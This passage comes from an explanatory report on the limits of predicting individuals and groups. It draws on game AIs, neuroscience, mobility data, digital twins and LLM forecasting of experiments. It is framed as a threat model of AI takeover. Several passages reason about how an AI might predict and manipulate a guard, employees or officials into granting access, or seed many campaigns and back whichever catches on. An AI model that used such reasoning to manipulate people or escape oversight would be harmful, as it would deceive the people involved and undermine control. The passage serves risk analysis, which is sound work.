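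The guarantee holds only if both players follow the rules. A robotics laboratory in Japan built a hand that beats people at rock-paper-scissors by filming the human hand with a high-speed camera and forming the winning shape as the human hand takes shape. Even perfectly random choices lose to it, because the robot sees each choice instead of predicting it. Gwern gave this as an example of winning by speed instead of psychology. He also listed ways to get a high score at pinball without playing well, such as moving the ball with a magnet or reprogramming the machine. An opponent who can act outside the rules can defeat a strategy that is unbeatable within them, and this applies to both sides of a conflict between people and AI.

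### Poker and Diplomacy

Poker shows how far a player can get without studying particular opponents. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Pluribus learned without any records of human play, by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single 64-core server, which they estimated cost about $144. During a game, it searched for improvements to its basic strategy, allowing for each player to switch among four styles of play later in the hand. It also worked out how it would act with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets would not give away its cards.

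In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals played under fixed aliases and could study one another's habits and the program's, but Pluribus did not adapt to their habits. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against such players. The margin of error is wide, but Pluribus also came out ahead in a second experiment, in which two professionals each played against five copies of the program. It won that one by 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

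Theory did not guarantee this result, since the guarantee against losing covers only two players. With three or more, the combined strategies may not be an equilibrium even if each player follows an equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a spot from a different arrangement, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. To do well, a player has to know which arrangement the others have in mind.

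Poker players can mostly ignore this problem because the rules forbid them to team up, but players of the board game Diplomacy can't. Seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private, though their promises aren't binding, and then reveal their moves at the same time. An attack usually succeeds only with support from other units, often another player's, so a player nobody trusts makes little progress.

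Researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, trained a program to play Diplomacy without negotiation, purely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, its way of playing was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, because it had learned a workable set of conventions different from the one people use.

Their next system, Cicero (2022), therefore included a model of human behaviour. They trained its language component on messages from tens of thousands of games between people. Its planning component predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then searched for moves that were strong but not too far from what a human might choose. In 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game.

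These systems are several years old, and later work has qualified both results. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues reported on about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually outplayed them, mainly through better tactics, but it was still poor at persuasion and deception. Its success is therefore good evidence that an AI can predict people well enough to coordinate with them in a restricted setting, but much weaker evidence that an AI can persuade them.

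The equilibrium approach also worked in Stratego, a two-player game with hidden pieces. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts through self-play, without modelling individual opponents. But programs trained this way only approximate an equilibrium, and the approximation can be poor. Brown and Sandholm noted that people had learned to beat programs that at first defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

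In a more striking case, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games by leading KataGo into one kind of position that KataGo misjudged, though it was not especially good at Go. In 2023 a strong amateur used the same method to win 14 games out of 15. The attackers could practise as often as they liked against an unchanging copy of their opponent. People may be able to do the same with an AI, but an AI has no unchanging copy of a person to practise against.

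### Which conflicts require predicting people

An agent does not need a model of its opponents when their interests are wholly opposed to its own, the rules are fixed, and it needs nothing from them. An inspector deciding when to check a warehouse that a smuggler hopes to use is roughly in this position. If she picks her days at random, he has no pattern to exploit. If an agent can also observe and react faster than its opponent, it may win by speed alone. But to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses, it needs a model of that opponent, and it exposes itself to a counterattack if the model is wrong or the opponent changes.

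An agent that needs people's help can hardly avoid modeling them. No random mixture of messages will reliably get a guard to open a door, because the guard loses nothing by ignoring them all. The agent has to know something about what he wants, what he believes and what would make him suspicious. If its model is rough, feedback can help it adjust over several attempts, but only if a failed attempt doesn't end the conversation.

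The more a takeover depends on people's cooperation, the more it therefore depends on predicting them. An AI that could succeed by breaking into computers and operating machines would be in a situation more like poker. If it needed employees to grant it access, or officials to look away, its situation would be more like Diplomacy, and the strong results from poker would be little evidence of its chances. Cicero's designers also had millions of messages from people playing the same game, whereas there may be few recorded precedents for someone deciding whether to break an important rule for an AI.

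## How predictable is one person?

An agent that needs someone's help has to predict how that person will respond. AI Impacts looked for the limits of these predictions in the brain. Other researchers have measured the limits by forecasting what people do, from a choice between heads and tails moments later to a child's school grades six years later.

### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts examined the evidence for chaos in people at every scale from atoms to whole societies, mostly following a 2003 review by Korn and Faure. A neuron fires when the voltage inside it passes a threshold. Hodgkin and Huxley derived the standard equations for this from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations can produce steady, regular or chaotic firing, depending on the conditions. Experimenters have seen signs of chaos in single neurons of sea slugs and lobsters, and clearer evidence in small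 networks. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

The evidence for chaos is weaker for the whole human brain. Researchers record its electrical activity with electrodes on the head, each of which picks up millions of neurons. Some find signs of chaos in normal recordings, while others have shown that certain kinds of noise look much the same. AI Impacts thought either chaos or noise would be a serious barrier to prediction. The clear cases of chaos are the epileptic seizures described earlier, with doubling times of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. For chaos in neurons generally, AI Impacts put the typical Lyapunov time at less than a second.

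AI Impacts inferred from that claim that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop behaving like the original within about a second, at least in whatever the chaotic parts control. They therefore expected an AI to gain little by testing its messages on a simulated brain.

One second is not quite the right limit, because the horizon also depends, as with pinball, on how accurate the copy is at the start. An error of one part in a million reaches full size after about 20 doublings, which take 6 to 10 seconds at the rate seen in seizures and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the rate seen in the guinea pig neurons. Both times are too short to rehearse a conversation, so the inference still holds.

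But an AI would not have to know the exact reply. Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting states and count how often it rains. An AI with a good copy of someone's brain could do the same with each message it was considering, and choose one that worked in 700 runs out of 1,000 over one that worked in 200. AI Impacts accepted that such statistical predictions might be possible, but warned that the odds could drift chaotically. The emulation argument therefore rules out predicting a person's response with certainty, but leaves open whether an AI could estimate the odds well enough to be useful.

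Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. Biologists have known since 1986 how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, but no simulation behaved like the worm when AI Impacts was writing in 2023. People predict one another with heuristics, partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. AI Impacts suggested that beyond the Lyapunov time these heuristics might predict better than a detailed simulation, just as historical averages predict the weather better than a model does beyond about ten days. AI Impacts took this as a reason to think that people are hard to manipulate, but the same point also means that a manipulator loses little by knowing nothing about the target's neurons.

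### Why conduct can be steadier than neurons

AI Impacts distinguished a weak claim, that some aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, from a strong one, that people's behaviour is unpredictable over long periods in general. They called the strong claim "clearly false", because we can predict some things about people long in advance. They expected those predictable things to depend on brain activity that isn't chaotic.

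A brain can also be chaotic at one moment and not the next. Neurons in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell normally fire chaotically. When the rabbit smells an odor it has learned, the firing settles into a repeating pattern that differs for each odor.

Conduct can also be regular because people correct themselves. Suppose a man means to be at his desk by nine. If he oversleeps he skips breakfast, and if the bus is late he walks faster from the stop. At each stage of the morning,

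new delay = k × old delay + fresh disturbance.

If a man on a journey makes up half of any delay at each stage, the fraction of the delay that remains, k, is one half. If each stage also adds at most 4 minutes of fresh delay, he is never more than 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 minutes late, however many stages there are. In a chaotic system, k would be greater than 1, and a lost minute would grow into a lost day. To predict when the man will arrive, a forecaster needs to know his goal and roughly how hard he works at it.

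A person supplies his own feedback, whereas in the last section it came from a controller outside the system. He gets help from timetables, and from employers and neighbours who would notice if he behaved oddly. This feedback corrects only the deviations he cares about. If he likes two sandwiches equally, his goals don't determine which he buys, but a trivial difference in mood might. A large enough shock, such as losing his job, changes his goals, and forecasts based on the old ones then fail all at once.

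### The next choice

In matching pennies, a player who chooses at random cannot lose on average. People find it hard to choose at random, and in the 1950s two researchers at Bell Laboratories built machines that exploited this. David Hagelbarger described his machine in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) as a step towards computers that could adjust to telephone customers' changing needs.

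*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how the machine worked. It sorted each play into one of eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or switched its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, it used a counter from −3 to +3 to track whether repeating or switching would have won more often recently. If it had won its last two plays in that situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of them, it followed the counter three times in four, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

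Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 plays out of 9,795, or 53.3 percent. A fair coin would almost never do so well over that many plays, so the players' choices did have patterns, but the machine's advantage was slight. Its skill is about 0.07, with random guessing as the baseline.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. According to the 1953 memo quoted in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine acted on a pattern only if the player had repeated it at least twice in the same situation, and otherwise chose at random. The two inventors connected their machines to play each other for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and got almost the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays.

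A more recent program models how people reason about their opponent. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), Tian, Li and colleagues assumed that players reason at different levels. The simplest player expects the opponent to repeat the last move, the next expects the opponent to reason that way, and so on. Their program estimated how each person moved between these levels after winning and losing. Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against it, and it beat 27 of them. When the same people played 150 rounds against a program that chose at random, neither side gained much on average.

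The players in these experiments had good reason to be unpredictable but still chose in predictable ways. However, the machines needed dozens of similar choices to learn from and predicted only the next one, and the players had almost nothing to lose in each round. These results don't show how to predict a decision that someone faces only once.

### The next hour and the next place

Mobile phones provide a much longer record of everyday behaviour. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) analysed three months of billing data for 50,000 people, chosen from about 10 million. Each call showed which phone mast the caller was near, which placed them within an area of about 3 square kilometres. The aim was to find how often the best possible method could correctly predict a person's area in the next hour.

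They measured unpredictability as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among 2^S equally likely options has S bits. A typical user who chose at random among their usual places would have had about 6 bits of entropy, equivalent to 64 places. Accounting for how often people visited each place, and in what order, reduced this to 0.8 bits, equivalent to 1.74 places.

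A theorem called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. For a person who moves among N places, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The first term is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. The second is the most uncertainty that can remain about the true place when the guess is wrong. Putting in 0.8 bits and 64 places gives an accuracy of about 93 percent, which is where most users in the study fell.

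The 93 percent figure is an upper bound on how accurately a person's movements could be predicted, and nobody had reached that accuracy. Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) applied the figure to behaviour in general, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, still describes it as an empirical demonstration.

Song et al. also considered a very simple rule, which is to guess that a person is wherever they have most often been at that hour of the week. People were there about 70 percent of the time, rising to 90 percent at night and dipping around lunchtime and in the early evening. These figures may overstate how well the rule predicts, because they describe past records and the rule was not tested on new ones. A typical user's location was unknown for about 70 percent of the hours, leaving only about four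 observations for each of the 168 hours of the week.

Even so, the rule uses only the day and the time, so unlike any forecast of a chaotic system, it should do as well two weeks ahead as one hour ahead, for as long as the person's routine lasts.

Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) analysed detailed location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study of students. With areas and time steps similar to those in the 2010 paper, guessing that a person would stay put was right 88 percent of the time, and the estimated ceiling was about 96 percent. Even the best possible method could therefore have been right in only about 7 more hours out of every 100.

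They then asked where people would go when they next moved. The estimated ceiling fell to 71 percent. A simple model that picked the place each person had most often gone to from their current location was right 40 percent of the time.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, tested a version of the simple model on 454 people in the same Copenhagen project. It was also right about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for always naming the person's most frequent destination, which is a skill of about 0.14. The skill was limited partly because 20 to 25 percent of moves were to places the person had not visited before in the data, and a model that chooses from past places gets all of those wrong. One student's weekly pattern was fairly regular until week 20, when the student's home location changed, and much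 of the routine with it.

Some published accuracies are far higher. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, reported 87 to 95 percent for 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. As Cuttone and colleagues point out, the task was to predict which county-sized area each person would be in at the end of the day, and for most people that is the one they live in. Knowing that a person will be at home tonight may be enough for someone planning to influence him, but these models are little help in predicting when he will do something unusual.

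The ceilings themselves are doubtful. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, calculated them by the 2010 method for three sets of location data and then beat them with neural networks, which should be impossible if the ceilings are true limits. They argued that the method misses long-term patterns and so overstates how random people are. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the data-compression technique behind the entropy estimates doesn't converge on the right value. Because nobody can observe the true limit in real data, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, judge rival estimates by scrambling the data to different degrees and checking whether the estimates change as they should.

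People may therefore be more predictable than the published ceilings imply, though it is unknown by how much. The 40 percent figure for predicting a person's next place is only what a simple model achieved in 2016.

### Six years ahead

The best-known test over a longer period is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around the year 2000. Research teams received nearly 13,000 variables on each family, collected up to the child's ninth birthday, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent had been laid off. The teams saw the true outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their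 predictions on other families.

The score was the skill measure used above, based on squared errors, with the average outcome as the baseline. Among 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, the best scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the errors are squared, a skill of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than the baseline's. The winning entries were only slightly better than a simple model using four variables that a social scientist had picked in advance.

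To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divided prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because a model has too few examples to learn how the variables relate to the outcome. Irreducible error would remain even with unlimited examples of the same kind. They traced it to three sources: events after data collection ends, facts the survey didn't cover, and facts it recorded badly.

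They use "irreducible" relative to a particular survey, so the term covers more uncertainty than it does in the definition at the start of this report. A better questionnaire would remove some of that uncertainty. An AI that read a family's messages every day would know many things the survey missed, but it still could not know in 2009 about an illness that begins in 2012.

The results count heavily against any plan that needs one particular person's life to unfold in a certain way over years. They are much less relevant to influencing someone over a week, because fewer unforeseen events happen in a week, and someone in contact with the person can learn of them as they happen.

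### AI models of individuals

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an attempt at a general model of how people choose. The researchers took an open language model from Meta and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment they compared, Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data it had not seen better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

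Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the same participant has done so far in the experiment. It is therefore predicting the next in a run of similar choices, much as Hagelbarger's machine did, though it can do so across a far wider range of tasks.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur captures how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could repeat back 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. A criticism from Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) matters more for prediction. They removed or falsified the instructions in some of the tasks and found that Centaur kept predicting the usual human choices, even when the new instructions should have led to different ones. If it partly relies on patterns in its training data instead of the situation described, it may fail in unfamiliar situations, where a prediction would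 be most valuable.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) tried to model named individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, the model matched people's answers about 69 percent of the time. When the same people were asked again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81 percent of the time. Park and colleagues reported the ratio of these two figures, 85 percent.

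Judging that figure requires a baseline. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model with no information about them can be right 80 percent of the time by always answering yes. When Park and colleagues gave the language model only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views, it still scored 71 percent on the same adjusted scale, so two hours of conversation added about 14 points.

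Other researchers call such models digital twins, and the largest test of them has been less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, George Gui, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported 19 new studies, given both to members of an American survey panel and to twins built from those people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's response and the twin's averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins accounted for about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the differences between people. The detailed personal data helped the twins rank people relative to one another but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

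The two results can be reconciled because they use different measures. A model can match a high percentage of a person's answers by knowing what most people say, but its predictions will correlate with answers across people only if it knows how those people differ. An AI that wants to influence one official needs both kinds of knowledge. These experiments suggest that language models of 2024 and 2025 knew a good deal about what most people say and not much about how people differ. More capable models may learn more from the same transcripts, though they can't recover what a person never revealed.

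### Answers and actions

Almost all the data in the last few studies are answers to questions, and people usually have nothing at stake when they answer. Park and colleagues also had their participants play games in which they shared or risked money. The simulations predicted these decisions less well than they predicted survey answers, and simulations based on interviews were not clearly better at it than simulations based on basic demographic facts.

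People also don't always do what they intend. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment changed people's intentions, for example to exercise or to use sunscreen. On average the treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. A model that predicted everyone's stated intentions perfectly would still make many mistakes about what they do.

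The gap can be much wider under pressure. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter instruct volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. He also described the procedure to 110 other people, including 39 psychiatrists, and all of them said they themselves would stop before the highest shock. The psychiatrists expected about one volunteer in a thousand to continue to the highest shock, but 26 of the 40 men in the first version of the experiment did.

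An AI trained on what people say about themselves could easily repeat the psychiatrists' mistake. But someone who knew almost no psychology and had watched a few sessions would have predicted better than they did. She would have been right about two times in three by guessing that the next man would obey. To do better, she would have needed to distinguish the 26 men who obeyed from the 14 who did not before the experiment began.

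## Are groups and institutions easier to predict than individuals?

It would have been much easier to estimate how many of Milgram's next 1,000 volunteers would obey than to predict which ones, as long as each man decided separately. But people often watch one another before they decide, and then a large group can be nearly as hard to predict as a small one.

### How far averaging helps

Suppose that each of n people says yes with probability p. The variance of one person's answer, meaning its average squared distance from the expected value, is p(1 − p). The variance of the share who say yes also depends on ρ, the correlation between any two people's answers. Adding up the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) terms for pairs of people, then dividing by n², gives

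variance of the share = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the usual measure of how far results fall from a forecast. With 10,000 independent people (ρ = 0) and p = 0.6, it is about 0.5 percentage points, so the result will be within one point of a 60 percent forecast about 95 percent of the time.

Now let ρ be 0.05. This is a weak connection, since learning that one person said yes raises the chance that another did from 60 to 62 percent. But the square bracket is now about 501 instead of 1, and the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. The share among these 10,000 people is as hard to forecast as the share among 20 independent ones. Adding more people barely helps, because the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p), and even with a million people the standard deviation is still about 11 points.

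Correlation adds less error to a forecast if the forecaster can observe its cause. If heavy rain keeps voters at home, she can check the weather forecast and lower her turnout estimate for everyone. The ρ that limits her accuracy is the correlation that remains after she has used everything she knows. When people copy one another, there may be nothing she can observe in advance.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

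Averaging works well in survey experiments, partly because respondents usually answer alone and so can't copy one another. Researchers also assign the treatment at random, so a news story that shifts everyone's answers shifts both groups about equally, and most of that shift cancels out when researchers compare the groups to estimate the treatment effect.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could forecast experimental treatment effects. They collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They described an imaginary respondent to the model, showed it the message real participants had seen, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary respondents, with and without the treatment,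 and took the difference between the average answers in the two conditions as the predicted effect.

GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Its training data might have included some of the experiments' results, but the correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when it was trained. A later version of the paper in *Nature*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, again found a strong correlation, roughly equal to that of pooled human forecasts.

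These correlations are far higher than the 0.2 that digital twins achieved for individuals, but they compare treatments, while the 0.2 compares people.

A high correlation can also hide a large error. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If every prediction were exactly double the truth, the correlation would be perfect, but each error would be as large as the effect itself. Someone who assumed that no treatment ever has an effect would make errors of the same size, so the forecasts would have zero skill relative to that baseline until they were halved. A forecaster who knows that this correction is needed can make it using a record of past experiments.

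The *Nature* version also covered 15 megastudies, which test many treatments against one another on the same outcome. This is closer to the situation of someone choosing the most effective of several approaches. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, but still comparable to those of pooled experts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 also roughly matched experts at predicting the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

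Tailoring an approach to a type of person requires predicting interactions as well as average effects. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a deadline hurries anxious people but annoys confident ones. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou used three language models to repeat 156 published experiments based on written scenarios. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, and they too overestimated the size of effects.

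Most of this evidence concerns what people answer after reading a text, whereas field experiments measure what people do in their everyday surroundings. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported that a model chose the right outcome for 78 percent of 276 field experiments. The model did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion*, a review of this work, also lists gender and non-Western settings as weak spots. The 78 percent is hard to judge without a baseline, because published experiments tend to report that the treatment worked, so a forecaster who always predicted success would often be right.

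GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are not an upper limit. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions then matched the distribution of human answers in unseen studies 36 percent better than before the training. But *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated respondents approximate people only some of the time and are unreliable substitutes for them.

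An AI that sends the same request to 100,000 people could therefore often guess which wording will work better, and would be able to measure the difference from the first few thousand replies. This would be little help if it needed a signature from one particular official.

### When people copy one another

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, found a way to run the same cultural market several times. They built a website, now known as the Music Lab, where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants were recruited from a website for teenagers.

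Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's appeal when nobody knew what others had chosen. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. If a song's appeal determined its success, it should have done about equally well in all eight.

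A song's share of downloads differed more between the worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. In a second experiment, Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity, which made earlier visitors' choices easier to notice. The gap between hits and failures grew, and so did the differences between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A repeat with 2,930 participants from quite different backgrounds gave similar results.

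More information about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds had the same songs and statistically indistinguishable groups of listeners. Salganik and colleagues concluded that copying limits prediction in a way that no amount of skill or information can overcome. Their experiment shows this only for forecasts made before the first visitor arrives.

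A simple model shows why the timing matters. A shop offers two songs, each of which starts with one download. Each new customer picks an earlier download at random and chooses the same song. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn. The first song's share eventually settles down, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The correlation between any two customers is one third, so by the formula above the standard deviation is about 29 points, however many customers come. Yet once there have been 100 downloads, a song with half of them has roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing within about 5 points of half. In this respect the shop resembles the pinball table with two chambers.

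### How far posts spread online

The Music Lab was small and artificial. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for the same limit in 852 million Twitter posts. They tried to predict how many times other users would repost each one, using only information available when it appeared. They scored their predictions with R², the skill measure based on squared errors, using the average number of reposts as the baseline.

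Facts about the content, even including how well the same link had done before, gave a skill below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how many reposts that person usually received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. Adding everything else barely improved it.

Martin and colleagues inferred that much of the remaining error was irreducible, though they accepted that better data or methods might reduce it. To test how much perfect knowledge would help, they simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. Each post had a reproduction number, the average number of people each sharer passes it on to. When all posts had the same number, a forecaster who knew it and knew who had started the post could reach a skill of about 0.93. When the number varied across posts by just 15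 percent around an average of 0.2, her skill fell to 0.60, even though she knew the exact number for every post. More infectious posts vary more in how far they spread, and they account for much of the total variance.

Small errors in her knowledge also made her predictions much worse. With an average reproduction number of 0.3, skill fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in her estimate rose from 20 to 30 percent. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) used a different model, in which a few people switch to a new choice and others may follow. Statistical models fitted to the simulations explained 32 to 46 percent of the variance in how far the switch spread, depending on the type of network.

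Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter that explained only about a third of the variance in how widely individual posts spread. But when its makers grouped posts by predicted spread, the average prediction and the average outcome agreed almost perfectly. Someone who publishes thousands of posts can therefore forecast her total audience much better than the audience of her next post.

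Forecasts also improve a great deal once a post has begun to spread, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its final takings. Martin and colleagues call using this early data "peeking" and exclude it, because they wanted to know whether anyone could design a success in advance. But an agent that doesn't much care which of its campaigns spreads can start twenty and put its effort behind whichever one catches on.

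An AI may also be able to influence an outcome that it can't forecast. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the inverted ranking did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. The researchers controlled the counts that everyone saw, which gave them more influence over the outcome than an ordinary participant has.

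Interactions between people can also make groups hard to predict when no one is imitating anyone else. AI Impacts found some of the clearest evidence of chaos in human groups in road traffic, where the flow of cars can vary chaotically even though each driver has a simple goal, such as getting home. They suspected that financial markets are hard to predict for a different reason: traders who discover a pattern make money from it until it disappears.

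### Politics and war

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts between the 1980s and 2003, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically had to predict whether something, such as a country's economic growth or a party's hold on power, would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average they did little better than someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

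Forecasts were better for questions about the nearer future. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament in which most questions had an answer within a year. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and found that the best 2 percent, whom they called superforecasters, stayed good from one year to the next. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead. The forecast horizon for world events therefore depends partly on the forecaster, as expected if some of the error comes from poor judgement.

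War is harder to forecast. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a research project based in Sweden and Norway, held a competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. The teams forecast two to seven months ahead, and many of them used machine learning. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that a baseline forecast of no change everywhere beat most of the models on common measures of accuracy.

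The "no change" baseline is usually right because most countries are at peace in most months. In the worldwide data that the project now uses, 87 percent of monthly country records show no deaths. But the baseline can never predict the start of a war, and Hegre and colleagues report that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in places that had been peaceful.

When the organisers tested the models on the years 2017 to 2019, accuracy declined gradually as the forecasts reached further ahead. In the live test, a few events affected accuracy more than how far ahead the forecasts reached. Fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which killed more than 1,300 people in a single month, accounted for much of the error in that month's forecasts. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that combining all the models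 gave better forecasts than the average model, though the best single models did better still.

Asking for a single number was part of the problem. A 1 percent chance of 100 deaths and the certainty of one death both have an expected value of one death, but they call for different preparations. For a second competition, covering July 2024 to June 2025, Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 teams to give the probability of every possible death toll. A model that shows where war has become ten times more likely than usual is useful to a relief agency, even if war remains unlikely there, but it is much less useful to a plotter whose plan needs a war to begin in a particular month.

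Language models now compete with people on political questions too. In the Metaculus Cup, the regular public contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, the best AI entry rose during 2025 from 25th place to eighth out of 549. In 2026 an AI won one of these seasonal cups for the first time. Professional forecasters are harder to beat than the public, and Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) reported preliminary results in which they were still ahead of the AIs.

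The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters on a steady supply of new questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

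An AI that wins forecasting contests is better than its rivals at judging events that are mostly weeks or months away. A forecaster can rank first on questions where even the best forecast is often wrong, so winning does not mean that events can now be predicted further ahead. But an AI that can make thousands of forecasts at once, and update each one as soon as news arrives, has an advantage over a government with a few dozen analysts.

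### Rules, deadlines and votes

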